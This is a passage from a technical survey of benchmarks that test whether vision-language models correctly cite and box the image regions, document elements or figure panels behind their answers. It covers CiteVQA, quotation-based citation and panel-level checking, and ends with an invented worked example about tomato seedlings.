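All these checks start with a known claim and a box. In *GAVEL*, the model receives an image and a sentence about it, and must find the error, explain it and draw a box around the place in the image that shows it. Human annotators wrote reference explanations and drew reference boxes for 5,606 test sentences.

Models explained the errors much better than they located them. GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, but only 17.4% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 with the reference. Qwen3-VL-30B located errors best, at 22.8%, and its explanations scored 62. GPT-5 also judged the explanations and may have favored its own. Most models drew boxes of about the right size, so the main problem was where they put them.

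The explanation and the box can also fail separately. In some of the published examples, a model picks out the false phrase but boxes the wrong area, and in others it draws a plausible box but gives a partly wrong explanation. A program that uses a VLM to find errors should therefore check both.

Some of the sentences contain no error, and on these GPT-5 scored lowest of the six models, at 58. InternVL3.5-8B, the weakest overall at explaining errors, scored highest, at 82. This is probably because GPT-5 tends to report errors that aren't there and InternVL tends to report none. Choosing a model as a checker therefore requires testing it on correct captions too.

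Training helps models locate regions. Fine-tuning a model on about 35,000 annotated sentences raised the share of its boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 12.1% to 30.2%, but raised its explanation score only from 54 to 58.

### Detecting a wrong box from inside the model

Someone who runs an open model can also look for signs of error in its internal activity. Cui and colleagues do this with the model's hidden state, the vector it has computed just before it writes the first coordinate. They fit a simple linear formula that predicts the box from this vector. The formula learns from about 2,000 boxes that the model wrote itself, so nobody has to label anything. If $r$ is the predicted box and $b$ is the box that the model then writes, the disagreement is

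$$u = 1 - \text{IoU}(r, b)$$

In three models, the predicted box matched the reference box only 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. The predicted box is therefore too inaccurate to correct the written box, but the written box is more likely to surround the wrong object when the two are far apart.

Cui and colleagues combine $u$ with a second score, which estimates from the hidden states how much the box would move if the image were shifted or the model answered again. They tested the combination on 1,200 descriptions of objects in photographs, with six open models. A person who reviewed the fifth of the boxes with the highest combined scores would find 60.7% of all the boxes drawn around the wrong object. The same person would find 50.5% by reviewing the fifth with the highest second scores, and 20% by reviewing a random fifth.

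The share of all errors found rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%, because the reviewer would find fewer badly drawn boxes on the right object. The method is therefore most useful when a box around the wrong object is the more serious mistake, as it usually is in a citation. It made generation at most 13% slower in the three models that Cui and colleagues timed, a far smaller slowdown than R-CoV's.

The method works poorly for small objects, because the predicted box is typically off by 7% to 8% of the image's width or height. On Objects365, where most of the boxes were small, $u$ didn't help. The method also requires access to the hidden states, which companies don't provide for their commercial models.

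The test's biggest gap on fabrication is that every description referred to something in the photograph. The method can flag a box around the wrong man, but nobody has tested whether it would flag a box cited as showing the woman who isn't in the painting.

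## Correct answers with wrong citations in long documents

In a long document, a model has to find the right page before it can box the right region, so a correct answer can easily come with the wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging 41 pages. The model has to answer each question and box every paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer.

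### How masking identifies the necessary evidence

AI models did most of the work of building the benchmark. A layout parser divided the pages into elements such as paragraphs and tables. Other models then collected elements that together support an answer and wrote a question about them from a template. Ma and colleagues kept a question only if a model could answer it from the collected elements and their pages, and only if Qwen3-VL-235B couldn't answer it without the document.

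They then used the necessity test described earlier, masking one element at a time. Suppose a question asks how much a factory's capacity grew, and the old and new capacities appear in different paragraphs. Hiding either paragraph makes the subtraction impossible, so both are necessary. The average question has 2.6 supporting elements, of which about 1.6 are necessary.

The masking covers only the elements that the models collected. If the document's summary repeats both capacities, a model that boxes the summary cites good evidence, but its box won't match the benchmark's. Experts who reviewed a sample of 200 questions rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5, which suggests that the listed regions do support the answers, though other regions may support them equally well.

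### Strict attributed accuracy

Ma and colleagues combine three scores for each question. A judge model compares the answer with the reference answer and gives it 0 to 5 points (Ans). A program computes recall (Rec), the share of necessary elements that a cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. The judge also looks at crops of the cited regions and gives 0 to 5 points for how well they support the answer (Rel). A reply passes if

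$$\text{Ans} \ge 4 \ \text{ and } \ (\text{Rel} \ge 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \ge 0.6)$$

Strict attributed accuracy (SAA) is the percentage of replies that pass.

The relevance score allows credit for good evidence that isn't on the benchmark's list, such as the summary in the factory example. It also makes SAA less strict than its name suggests. GPT-5.4's average recall was only 31%, but its SAA was 59%. With that average, at most 52% of its replies could have reached a recall of 0.6, so at least 7 points of its SAA must come from replies that passed only because of the judge's relevance score. On a sample of 200 questions, the judge's average relevance scores were within 0.16 points of human experts' averages, but scores for individual replies could have differed more.

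### Answers and citations compared

The table shows results for seven of the 20 models. The answer score is the judge's average rating out of 100, not the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Answer score | Right page cited (%) | Necessary elements boxed (%) | SAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
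| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.6 | 47.3 | 5.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest SAA overall, and Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest among open models. The quality of a model's answers is a poor predictor of the quality of its citations. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answered about equally well, but GPT-5.4's SAA was more than three times as high. The results date from May 2026, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra.

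One question was about the hourly rates of two jobs in a contract's optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead, but it drew its citation box around a different price table, which listed $145 for the first year. A reader who checked the citation would probably conclude that the correct answer was wrong.

In another example, Qwen3-VL-235B's answer got full marks and its coordinates were valid, but the reply failed because of its citations. When Ma and colleagues cropped the page at those coordinates, some crops were blank and others cut off part of the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on the same question with one slightly misplaced box and one nearly perfect one.

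Ma and colleagues also sorted the failed replies by cause. Depending on the model, 35% to 52% had a correct answer but cited the wrong page or element, and only 1% to 5% had a badly drawn box around the right element. Nearly all the rest had wrong answers. They conclude that the models cite the wrong evidence rather than draw imprecise boxes. But their "wrong element" category includes any box on the right page that barely touches the necessary evidence. The blank crops could fall into it too. A model is unlikely to have chosen an empty part of the page as evidence, and may instead have found the right paragraph but written the wrong coordinates for it.

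The gap between open and commercial models is also partly due to differences in image input. The Gemini models read the PDF files directly, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus received full-resolution pages. For most open models, Ma and colleagues shrank the pages to at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. When they halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5% to 11.8%, but its answer score only from 72.3 to 66.8. Low resolution seems to harm citations more than answers, though it can't explain Qwen3.6-Plus's low SAA.

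### Quotations instead of coordinates

Liu and colleagues used their quotation method, described earlier, to test whether having to write coordinates causes the wrong citations. They gave six open models 719 single-document CiteVQA questions twice, with the same pages each time. The first time, each model cited its evidence by writing box coordinates. The second time, it quoted the evidence, and a retriever matched each quotation with a block of the document.

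They measured the attribution hallucination rate (AH), the share of correct answers that fail on evidence:

$$\text{AH} = P(\text{SAA} = 0 \mid \text{Ans} \ge 4)$$

The table shows percentages first with coordinates, then with quotations. These figures aren't directly comparable with those above because the judge was different from the one in CiteVQA.

| Model | Necessary elements found | Attribution hallucination | SAA |
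|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 → 39.9 | 97.0 → 41.2 | 1.4 → 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 → 34.9 | 92.1 → 47.0 | 3.8 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 → 25.9 | 87.3 → 65.4 | 11.0 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 → 46.9 | 82.1 → 40.5 | 16.1 → 51.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 → 29.9 | 95.9 → 48.0 | 1.0 → 10.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 → 44.5 | 87.1 → 38.6 | 9.2 → 42.4 |

Quotations helped every model considerably but didn't improve the answers. In five models, the answer score changed by at most 2.3 points, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it fell by 6.2, mostly on questions that needed a calculation. The prompt for coordinates includes a worked calculation, which led the model to write out its arithmetic, while the prompt for quotations specified JSON and tended to produce an answer without the working.

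The AH rate counts missing citations as failures, along with wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B often failed to give readable quotations, which probably accounts for much of its 65.4% AH rate.

### Finding evidence and writing coordinates

The quotation method adds a layout parser and a retriever, so the improvement might come from them rather than from the models. Liu and colleagues therefore tested other ways to choose the blocks. The table gives the range across the six models:

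| How the system chose the region | Necessary elements found (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own box | 0.3–7.8 |
| The block that best matches the model's box on that page | 5.0–23.5 |
| A search with the question alone | 22.7–29.1 |
| A search with the question and the model's answer | 32.5–42.8 |
| A search with the model's quotations | 25.2–44.5 |

Replacing each box with a whole paragraph, table or figure fixes its size and edges but helped much less than quotations, so imprecise edges are only a small part of the problem. A wrong page number also makes a coordinate citation wrong, but it doesn't affect the retriever, which searches the whole document.

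Searching with the question alone is more informative because it uses nothing the model wrote about the evidence. In every case, it found more of the necessary elements than the model's own boxes did. For Gemma-3-12B, it found 29.1% of them, almost as many as the model's quotations did (29.9%). Much of the improvement over the boxes clearly comes from the retriever.

Adding the model's answer to the search made it about as good as quotations, and better for three of the models. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models already express the location of their evidence in language. A simpler explanation may be enough. A correct answer usually shares names and numbers with the passage that supports it, so a search would find that passage even if the model had guessed the answer or learned it in training. But the quotations do add something, since on questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered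 correctly, they found 52.1% of the necessary elements, compared with 45.0% for the search with question and answer.

The results show that a model's coordinates can greatly understate how well its text identifies the evidence, but they don't prove that the model used that evidence. Coordinates can still work as a format, since Gemini 3.1 Pro does well with them.

The comparison may also be flawed, because Liu and colleagues kept the official CiteVQA prompt unchanged, including the example boxes whose axes appear to be swapped. Some models may have imitated those examples. Matching each box with a block wouldn't fix this, because a box with swapped axes usually covers the wrong part of the page. A test with corrected examples would show how much of the failure is due to the prompt.

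Quotations work worst for figures, which a model can usually cite only through a caption or a note. With quotations, Qwen3.5-27B found 43.8% of the necessary text elements and 35.1% of the tables, but only 12.7% of the figures. With coordinates, it found 11.3% of the figures, so quotations gave it almost no advantage for them. Only 71 of the necessary elements were figures, so the percentages for figures are rough.

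### Training without region labels

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence without telling it which regions were correct. The training used 1,584 questions with reference answers. The model wrote eight replies to each question, the retriever found the regions, and a judge scored the answer ($a$), the relevance of the regions ($e_\text{rel}$) and how much of the needed information they covered ($e_\text{cov}$), each from 0 to 5. The reward was

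$$r = \frac{a}{5} \times \frac{e_\text{rel} + e_\text{cov}}{10}$$

A perfect answer whose evidence scores 4 for relevance and 2 for coverage gets 0.6 overall, and an answer that scores 0 gets 0 overall, however good its evidence. The judge sees the regions instead of the quotations, so a fluent quotation that leads to the wrong paragraph doesn't raise the score.

SAA rose from 22.4% to 33.8%, and the AH rate fell from 41.2% to 28.4%. The initial 22.4% already includes the benefit of using quotations, since the same model scored 1.4% with coordinates.

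Much of the improvement came from citing more. The average reply cited 4.6 regions, up from 2.1, so a reader has more than twice as many to check, and citation precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When Liu and colleagues kept only as many citations as the untrained model had given, the trained model found fewer necessary elements than before (about 31%, down from 40%). Still, the extra regions weren't just padding, because SAA also rose when the researchers required a high relevance score and ignored recall.

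### Models trained to cite boxes

Other researchers have trained models to produce better boxes. *VISA* (2025), an early example for documents, trained a version of Qwen2-VL to answer questions about page screenshots and box the evidence. *Look as You Think* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to give boxes at each step of its reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, both systems worked with only a few candidate pages, which made the search much easier than in CiteVQA.

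De Grandis and colleagues built DocAttriBench, from September 2026, partly to provide training data on a larger scale. It has about 296,000 questions on single pages. Like CiteVQA, it identifies evidence by masking, but it doesn't require the answer to change. For each region $Q$, it measures

$$\Delta_Q = \log \rho(I_{-Q}) - \log \rho(I)$$

where $I$ is the page, $I_{-Q}$ is the page with $Q$ masked, and $\rho$ is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the known answer is to a model. The region with the highest $\Delta_Q$ becomes the evidence. De Grandis and colleagues drop a question if that value is too low or too close to the second highest, which removes many questions whose answer appears twice on the page.

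They then trained three models on these data. The table gives averages over the same six test sets as before, calculated from the paper's scores:

| Model | Answer accuracy, before → after (%) | Answer and box both correct, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.2 → 63.9 | 4.0 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 → 61.0 | 9.2 → 38.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.8 → 58.4 | 7.1 → 34.5 |

The citations improved greatly, but the answers improved in only one model, getting worse in another and staying about the same in the third. Part of the gain in citations may come from learning how large the benchmark's boxes are. On the same test sets, VISA got both the answer and the box right 23.2% of the time, nearly as often as the much larger untrained Qwen3-VL-32B (27.2%).

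Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Evidence*, found a similar pattern on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each model received five screenshots that included the necessary pages. GPT-5 answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but located the evidence for only 31.7%. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to give a box for each step answered 82.3% correctly and located the evidence for 80.4%. The matching was lenient, since a box could pass if its center was inside the right region.

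A version trained without the first stage, in which the model learns to locate a single piece of evidence, scored about 7 points lower than the full model on location and 1.2 points lower on answers. On presentation slides, its answer score was 3.6 points lower. Practice in locating evidence may help the answers a little, but the first stage also gave the model more training overall. A fairer comparison would be a model trained equally long on the same questions without boxes.

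### What follows for fabrication

The attribution hallucination rate covers only correct answers, so a lower rate doesn't mean that a model makes fewer false statements. To show that asking for citations reduces false statements, a study would have to count them on the same questions with and without a citation request. None of the experiments above does this. CiteVQA and *Chain of Evidence* always ask for boxes, as do all three DocAttriBench tasks, and the quotation study compares two ways of citing.

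Ma and colleagues suggest that better citations could also lead to better answers. In their results, answers tend to be better when the cited evidence is better, but easy questions would produce the same pattern. They also gave four open models only the pages that contained the evidence, which raised answer scores by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This shows that finding the right pages matters, but the researchers supplied those pages, much as an outside detector supplies boxes, so the gain is only weak evidence of what happens when a user merely asks for citations. CiteVQA also contains only questions that can be answered from its documents, so it can't be used to test whether asking for citations makes a model more likely to report that the evidence is missing.

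By these figures, a bad citation is a poor reason to reject an answer. With coordinates, about 90 of every 100 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were correct, but 74 of those 90 had a wrong or missing citation. A program that rejected every answer without good evidence would therefore reject 74 correct answers and at most 10 incorrect ones. With quotations, about 87 answers were correct and 35 of those had bad evidence, so the program would reject 35 correct answers and at most 13 incorrect ones.

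Good citations are more useful to a reader, but how much the reader can trust them depends on how often a false answer cites a region that seems to support it. SAA doesn't measure this, because it counts every false answer as a failure regardless of the region cited.

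## Panel citations in scientific figures

De Grandis and colleagues require a box around the whole figure. This works for a single chart, but a figure in a scientific paper may combine a dozen lettered charts and images, called panels, and readers can't tell from a box around all of them which panel is being cited.

Panels also depend on one another. The claim that treated cells grew faster at 37 °C might rest on a curve in panel C, a legend printed only in panel A and a temperature stated only in the caption. *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on figures averaging 14.3 panels. On multiple-choice questions about which experimental condition a panel shows, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 59.7%. On questions about trends across panels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 60.7% for questions involving one relation to 34.0%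 for those involving four. Most published figures are simpler than these, since Ding and colleagues discarded the 78% of candidate figures that had six panels or fewer.

The caption is part of the evidence, but a model can use it to judge a claim correctly without reading the figure. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if a figure supports a claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. On biology claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.68 with the figure and caption, 0.60 with the figure alone and 0.58 with the caption alone. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model read the right panel.

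### Labels and boxes

A panel label is easier to write than a bounding box. It has no coordinates to mix up, it stays valid when a program resizes the image, and it matches the letters in the caption, so a reader can go straight from "C" to the text about panel C. But a label is also easier to guess, since a letter picked at random in a four-panel figure is right a quarter of the time.

A panel label is less precise than a tight bounding box, but added words can narrow the citation to one curve or bar, as in "panel C, orange line, week 6". A person can check that citation without coordinates.

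In *SciLens*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a claim checker around descriptions of this kind. Before it reads any values from a figure, it matches each part of the claim to a panel, an axis, a legend entry or a category. If the claim or caption says that the red line is the control group, the checker checks this against the image. The test paired original figures with altered ones, for example with two legend entries swapped, and a model had to judge the same claim correctly for both. Qwen3-VL-30B did so for 38.8% of 116 pairs when asked directly and for 54.3% with SciLens. The system also makes several calls and uses extra views of the figure, so the matching step may not account for all of the improvement.

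Simply asking a model to name the panels first has worked less well. Lal and colleagues tried this with four models on the biology claims. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.47 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.46 to 0.40, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and InternVL3's didn't change. The models named too many panels. They found 68% to 80% of the relevant ones, but only 37% to 62% of the panels they named were relevant. Panels counted as relevant only if the source paper cites them for the claim, so a few of the "irrelevant" ones may also hold good evidence.

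In a sample of 101 claims, telling the models which panels were relevant improved their verdicts, and showing them only those panels improved the verdicts further. In the R-CoV experiments, cropping made results worse because the surroundings helped the model recognize objects such as a chair. A panel can usually be understood without its surroundings more easily than such an object can, unless its legend is outside the panel.

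### Wrong facts behind correct answers

In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked the explanations models give for their answers about such figures. Their benchmark has 2,650 four-option questions, all reviewed by people. In 495 of them, the model combines observations it can look up separately. In the other 2,155, it has to use one finding to choose what to look up next. For example, it may have to find the patient group with the highest sensory score at six months and then read that group's motor score at twelve months.

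Each model received the full figure, any definitions it needed, descriptions of the panels and a request for a brief explanation and a choice. For 251 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra compared the explanations of 15 models with the reference records and graded four things:

- *object*: whether the model picked the right sample, group or material;
- *condition*: whether it used the right treatment, time or rule of comparison;
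- *binding*: whether it followed its chosen object to the matching place in another panel;
- *readout*: whether it read, compared or calculated correctly at that place.

The last two grades, binding and readout, are judged relative to the object the model chose, even if that choice was wrong. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B was supposed to follow a group of mouse cells to another panel but chose the human group instead. It then found the human group's bar and read it correctly, so it failed on the object but passed on binding and readout. In another, it chose the right material and panel but reported that sharp peaks vanished at 150–200 °C, when the panel shows 200–230 °C.

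The table gives results for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Object | Condition | Binding | Readout | Answer | Answer and all four | Correct answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 85.3 | 90.8 | 94.4 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 66.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.5 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 62.5 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.9 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.4 | 18.8 |
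| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.1 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 57.0 | 17.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 59.4 | 70.5 | 76.1 | 26.7 | 45.0 | 14.3 | 56.6 |

Across the 15 models, 8.42% to 56.64% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error. Readout had the highest rate of explicit errors in every model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.4 mini, but its explanations were sound less often.

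Some of these errors are near misses. InternVL3.5-38B identified the right protein state but gave its change as about −10 percentage points when it was −6. Others probably come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. Molmo2, which scored 45%, would then have known about 27% of the answers and guessed another 18% correctly, so about 41% of its correct answers would be luck. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same calculation gives 11%. The estimate is crude because a model can often rule out an option or two, but it suggests that luck accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak models.

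A test without images supports the same conclusion. On 247 questions, removing the figure lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 67.3% to 34.5%, but lowered InternVL3.5-38B's only from 38.6% to 33.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues didn't ask for panel citations, so these numbers measure errors in explanations, not how often a model would have cited the wrong panel.

### Which kinds of help worked

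Lu and colleagues then gave three models two kinds of help on 57 questions. One was a verified hint that named the right object and condition but not the measurement. The other was the full figure with four overlapping tiles, each covering about a quarter of it. They counted how often the models read the correct value at the correct place.

Qwen3.5-35B made 29 correct readings without help, 42 with the hint, 30 with the tiles and 39 with both. Part of the gain from the hint is built in, since the measure requires the right target and the hint names it. But with the hint, the model also chose the right answer on eight more questions. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B did best with both, making 25 correct readings without help, 32 with the hint and 36 with both. On the question about motor scores, it found the right patient group with the hint but still misread the value as about 0. With the tiles as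 well, it correctly read about 0.5.

A user who knows which sample and condition they want should therefore name them. However, the hints in the experiment were always true, whereas a user who guesses the condition wrongly introduces a false premise.

The reply format also affects accuracy. On the 247 questions, Qwen3.5-35B scored 67.6% when asked for a brief explanation, but 50.6% when asked to fill in four fields. Its replies averaged 111 tokens with the fields, down from 557, and its score was close to the 48.2% it got when it gave only an answer. GLM-4.6V-Flash gave no readable choice in 85% of its four-field replies. Qwen3.5-4B did slightly better with the fields, but it is safer to let a model explain first and then ask for the structured citation.

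### Finding the panels automatically

*FigEx2* (Song, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to locate each panel in a figure and identify its letter. A VLM first writes a short caption for each panel, using only the picture. A separate detector then uses the VLM's internal representation of those captions to predict each panel's box and letter. The captions help because names of genes, cells or diseases are often printed inside the panel they belong to, and the training steers the detector's attention toward those names.

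The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses panels or adds false ones. Here a box counts only if it has the right letter and an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Figures | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted for boxes | Detector alone | FigEx2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (BioSci-Fig-Cap) | 0.578 | 0.830 | 0.906 |
| Medical (MedICaT) | 0.309 | 0.181 | 0.405 |
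| Physics | 0.447 | 0.418 | 0.515 |
| Chemistry | 0.431 | 0.411 | 0.511 |

FigEx2 was not trained on the physics and chemistry figures, and it scores little more than half as high on them as on the biomedical ones. It also draws only upright rectangles, which suit a neat grid better than overlapping or irregular panels. The annotators rejected figures that used the same letter twice, so its performance on those is unknown.

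Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Panel to Pixel*, used a prompt instead of a trained detector. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the figure, its caption and the paper's title and abstract, and asked it to return JSON with each panel's identifier, a box, the exact words of the caption that belong to the panel, and a description of one or two sentences. They repeated the request on different crops and scales and merged the results. In a manual check of 2,000 images, the method had split about 80% of the multi-panel figures correctly. Legends, insets and shared axes are typical sources of error.

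Two details of this prompt need to change if the panel list is used to check citations. The prompt tells the model to label a single-panel figure "A" even if no letter is printed on it, so a later citation could refer to a label that the reader can't find. It also tells the model to use the title, abstract and caption when describing a panel. The description may then repeat the paper's claims, which would make it useless as an independent check on them.

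An error in the panel list affects every later step. If the list swaps C and D, the program will crop D when a model correctly cites C, and the citation will look wrong. If the crop cuts off the legend, a checker may have to guess which line is which. A condition stated once for the whole figure, such as "all cells were treated for 24 hours", has no panel letter, so a program that splits the caption by letter can drop it.

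If a model cites the right panel 90% of the time and the panel list is right for 80% of figures, only 72% of citations lead to the right crop, assuming that the two are independent and that a faulty list makes every citation to that figure wrong. The real loss would usually be smaller, since a faulty list may have only one bad panel. Comparing the letters in the list with those in the caption takes little computation and catches missing and extra panels, but not swapped ones.

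### An invented example with four panels

The figure, its data and the replies below are invented. The figure shows tomato seedlings, watered either daily or weekly:

- Panel A has photographs of the seedlings and the legend for the whole figure: blue for daily, orange for weekly.
- Panel B is a line chart of height over six weeks.
- Panel C is another line chart with the same axes.
- Panel D is a bar chart of root mass.

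The caption reads: "(A) Seedlings at week 6. (B) Height at 20 °C. (C) Height at 30 °C. (D) Root mass at 20 °C." In panel B, the daily line reaches 30 cm at week 6 and the weekly line reaches 27 cm. In panel C, the daily line reaches 24 cm at week 6 and the weekly line reaches 15 cm.

"Why did weekly watering make the seedlings taller at 30 °C?" is a leading question. To check it, the user lists its assumptions, as in the rewriting procedure. It assumes that the seedlings watered weekly were taller and that the watering was the reason. Panel C contradicts the first assumption.

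A question is neutral if the model could truthfully give any of the possible replies, including that the figure lacks the data. An example is "At 30 °C and week 6, were the seedlings watered weekly taller than, shorter than or the same height as those watered daily, or does the figure not show this?"

**The request for panel and condition.**

> Explain your answer briefly. Then give the panel you read the heights from, the panel with the legend, each line's color, the caption's exact words for the temperature, and both heights in centimeters. Write "not shown" for anything you can't find.

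A correct reply says "shorter" and cites panel C for the heights, panel A for the legend, orange for weekly and blue for daily, "Height at 30 °C", and heights of 15 and 24 cm. The checks follow the same order as for other regions, with the cheapest first:

1. A program confirms that the caption has panels A and C, and that the quoted words stand next to "(C)".
2. A fresh model sees panel A and answers "What does each color stand for?"
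3. A fresh model sees panel C and answers "How high is each line at week 6?", without the heights from the first reply.

Three faulty replies show why one check isn't enough:

| Panel cited | Weekly and daily heights | Answer | What went wrong | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 19 and 24 cm | Shorter | Misread the orange line | Check 3 |
| B | 27 and 30 cm | Shorter | Read the 20 °C chart | Check 1 |
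| C | 24 and 15 cm | Taller | Swapped the colors | Check 2 |

The first two replies reach the right answer. The one that cites panel B is a case of attribution hallucination, although it reads that panel correctly. The reply with 19 cm cites the right panel and the right line, so a panel label or even a tight box would look correct. Only a second reading of the chart exposes the mistake, and a person should do that reading if the number matters, because models fail most often at readout. The error doesn't affect a user who only wants to know which seedlings were shorter, but it changes the difference in height from 9 cm to 5 cm for a user who needs that figure.
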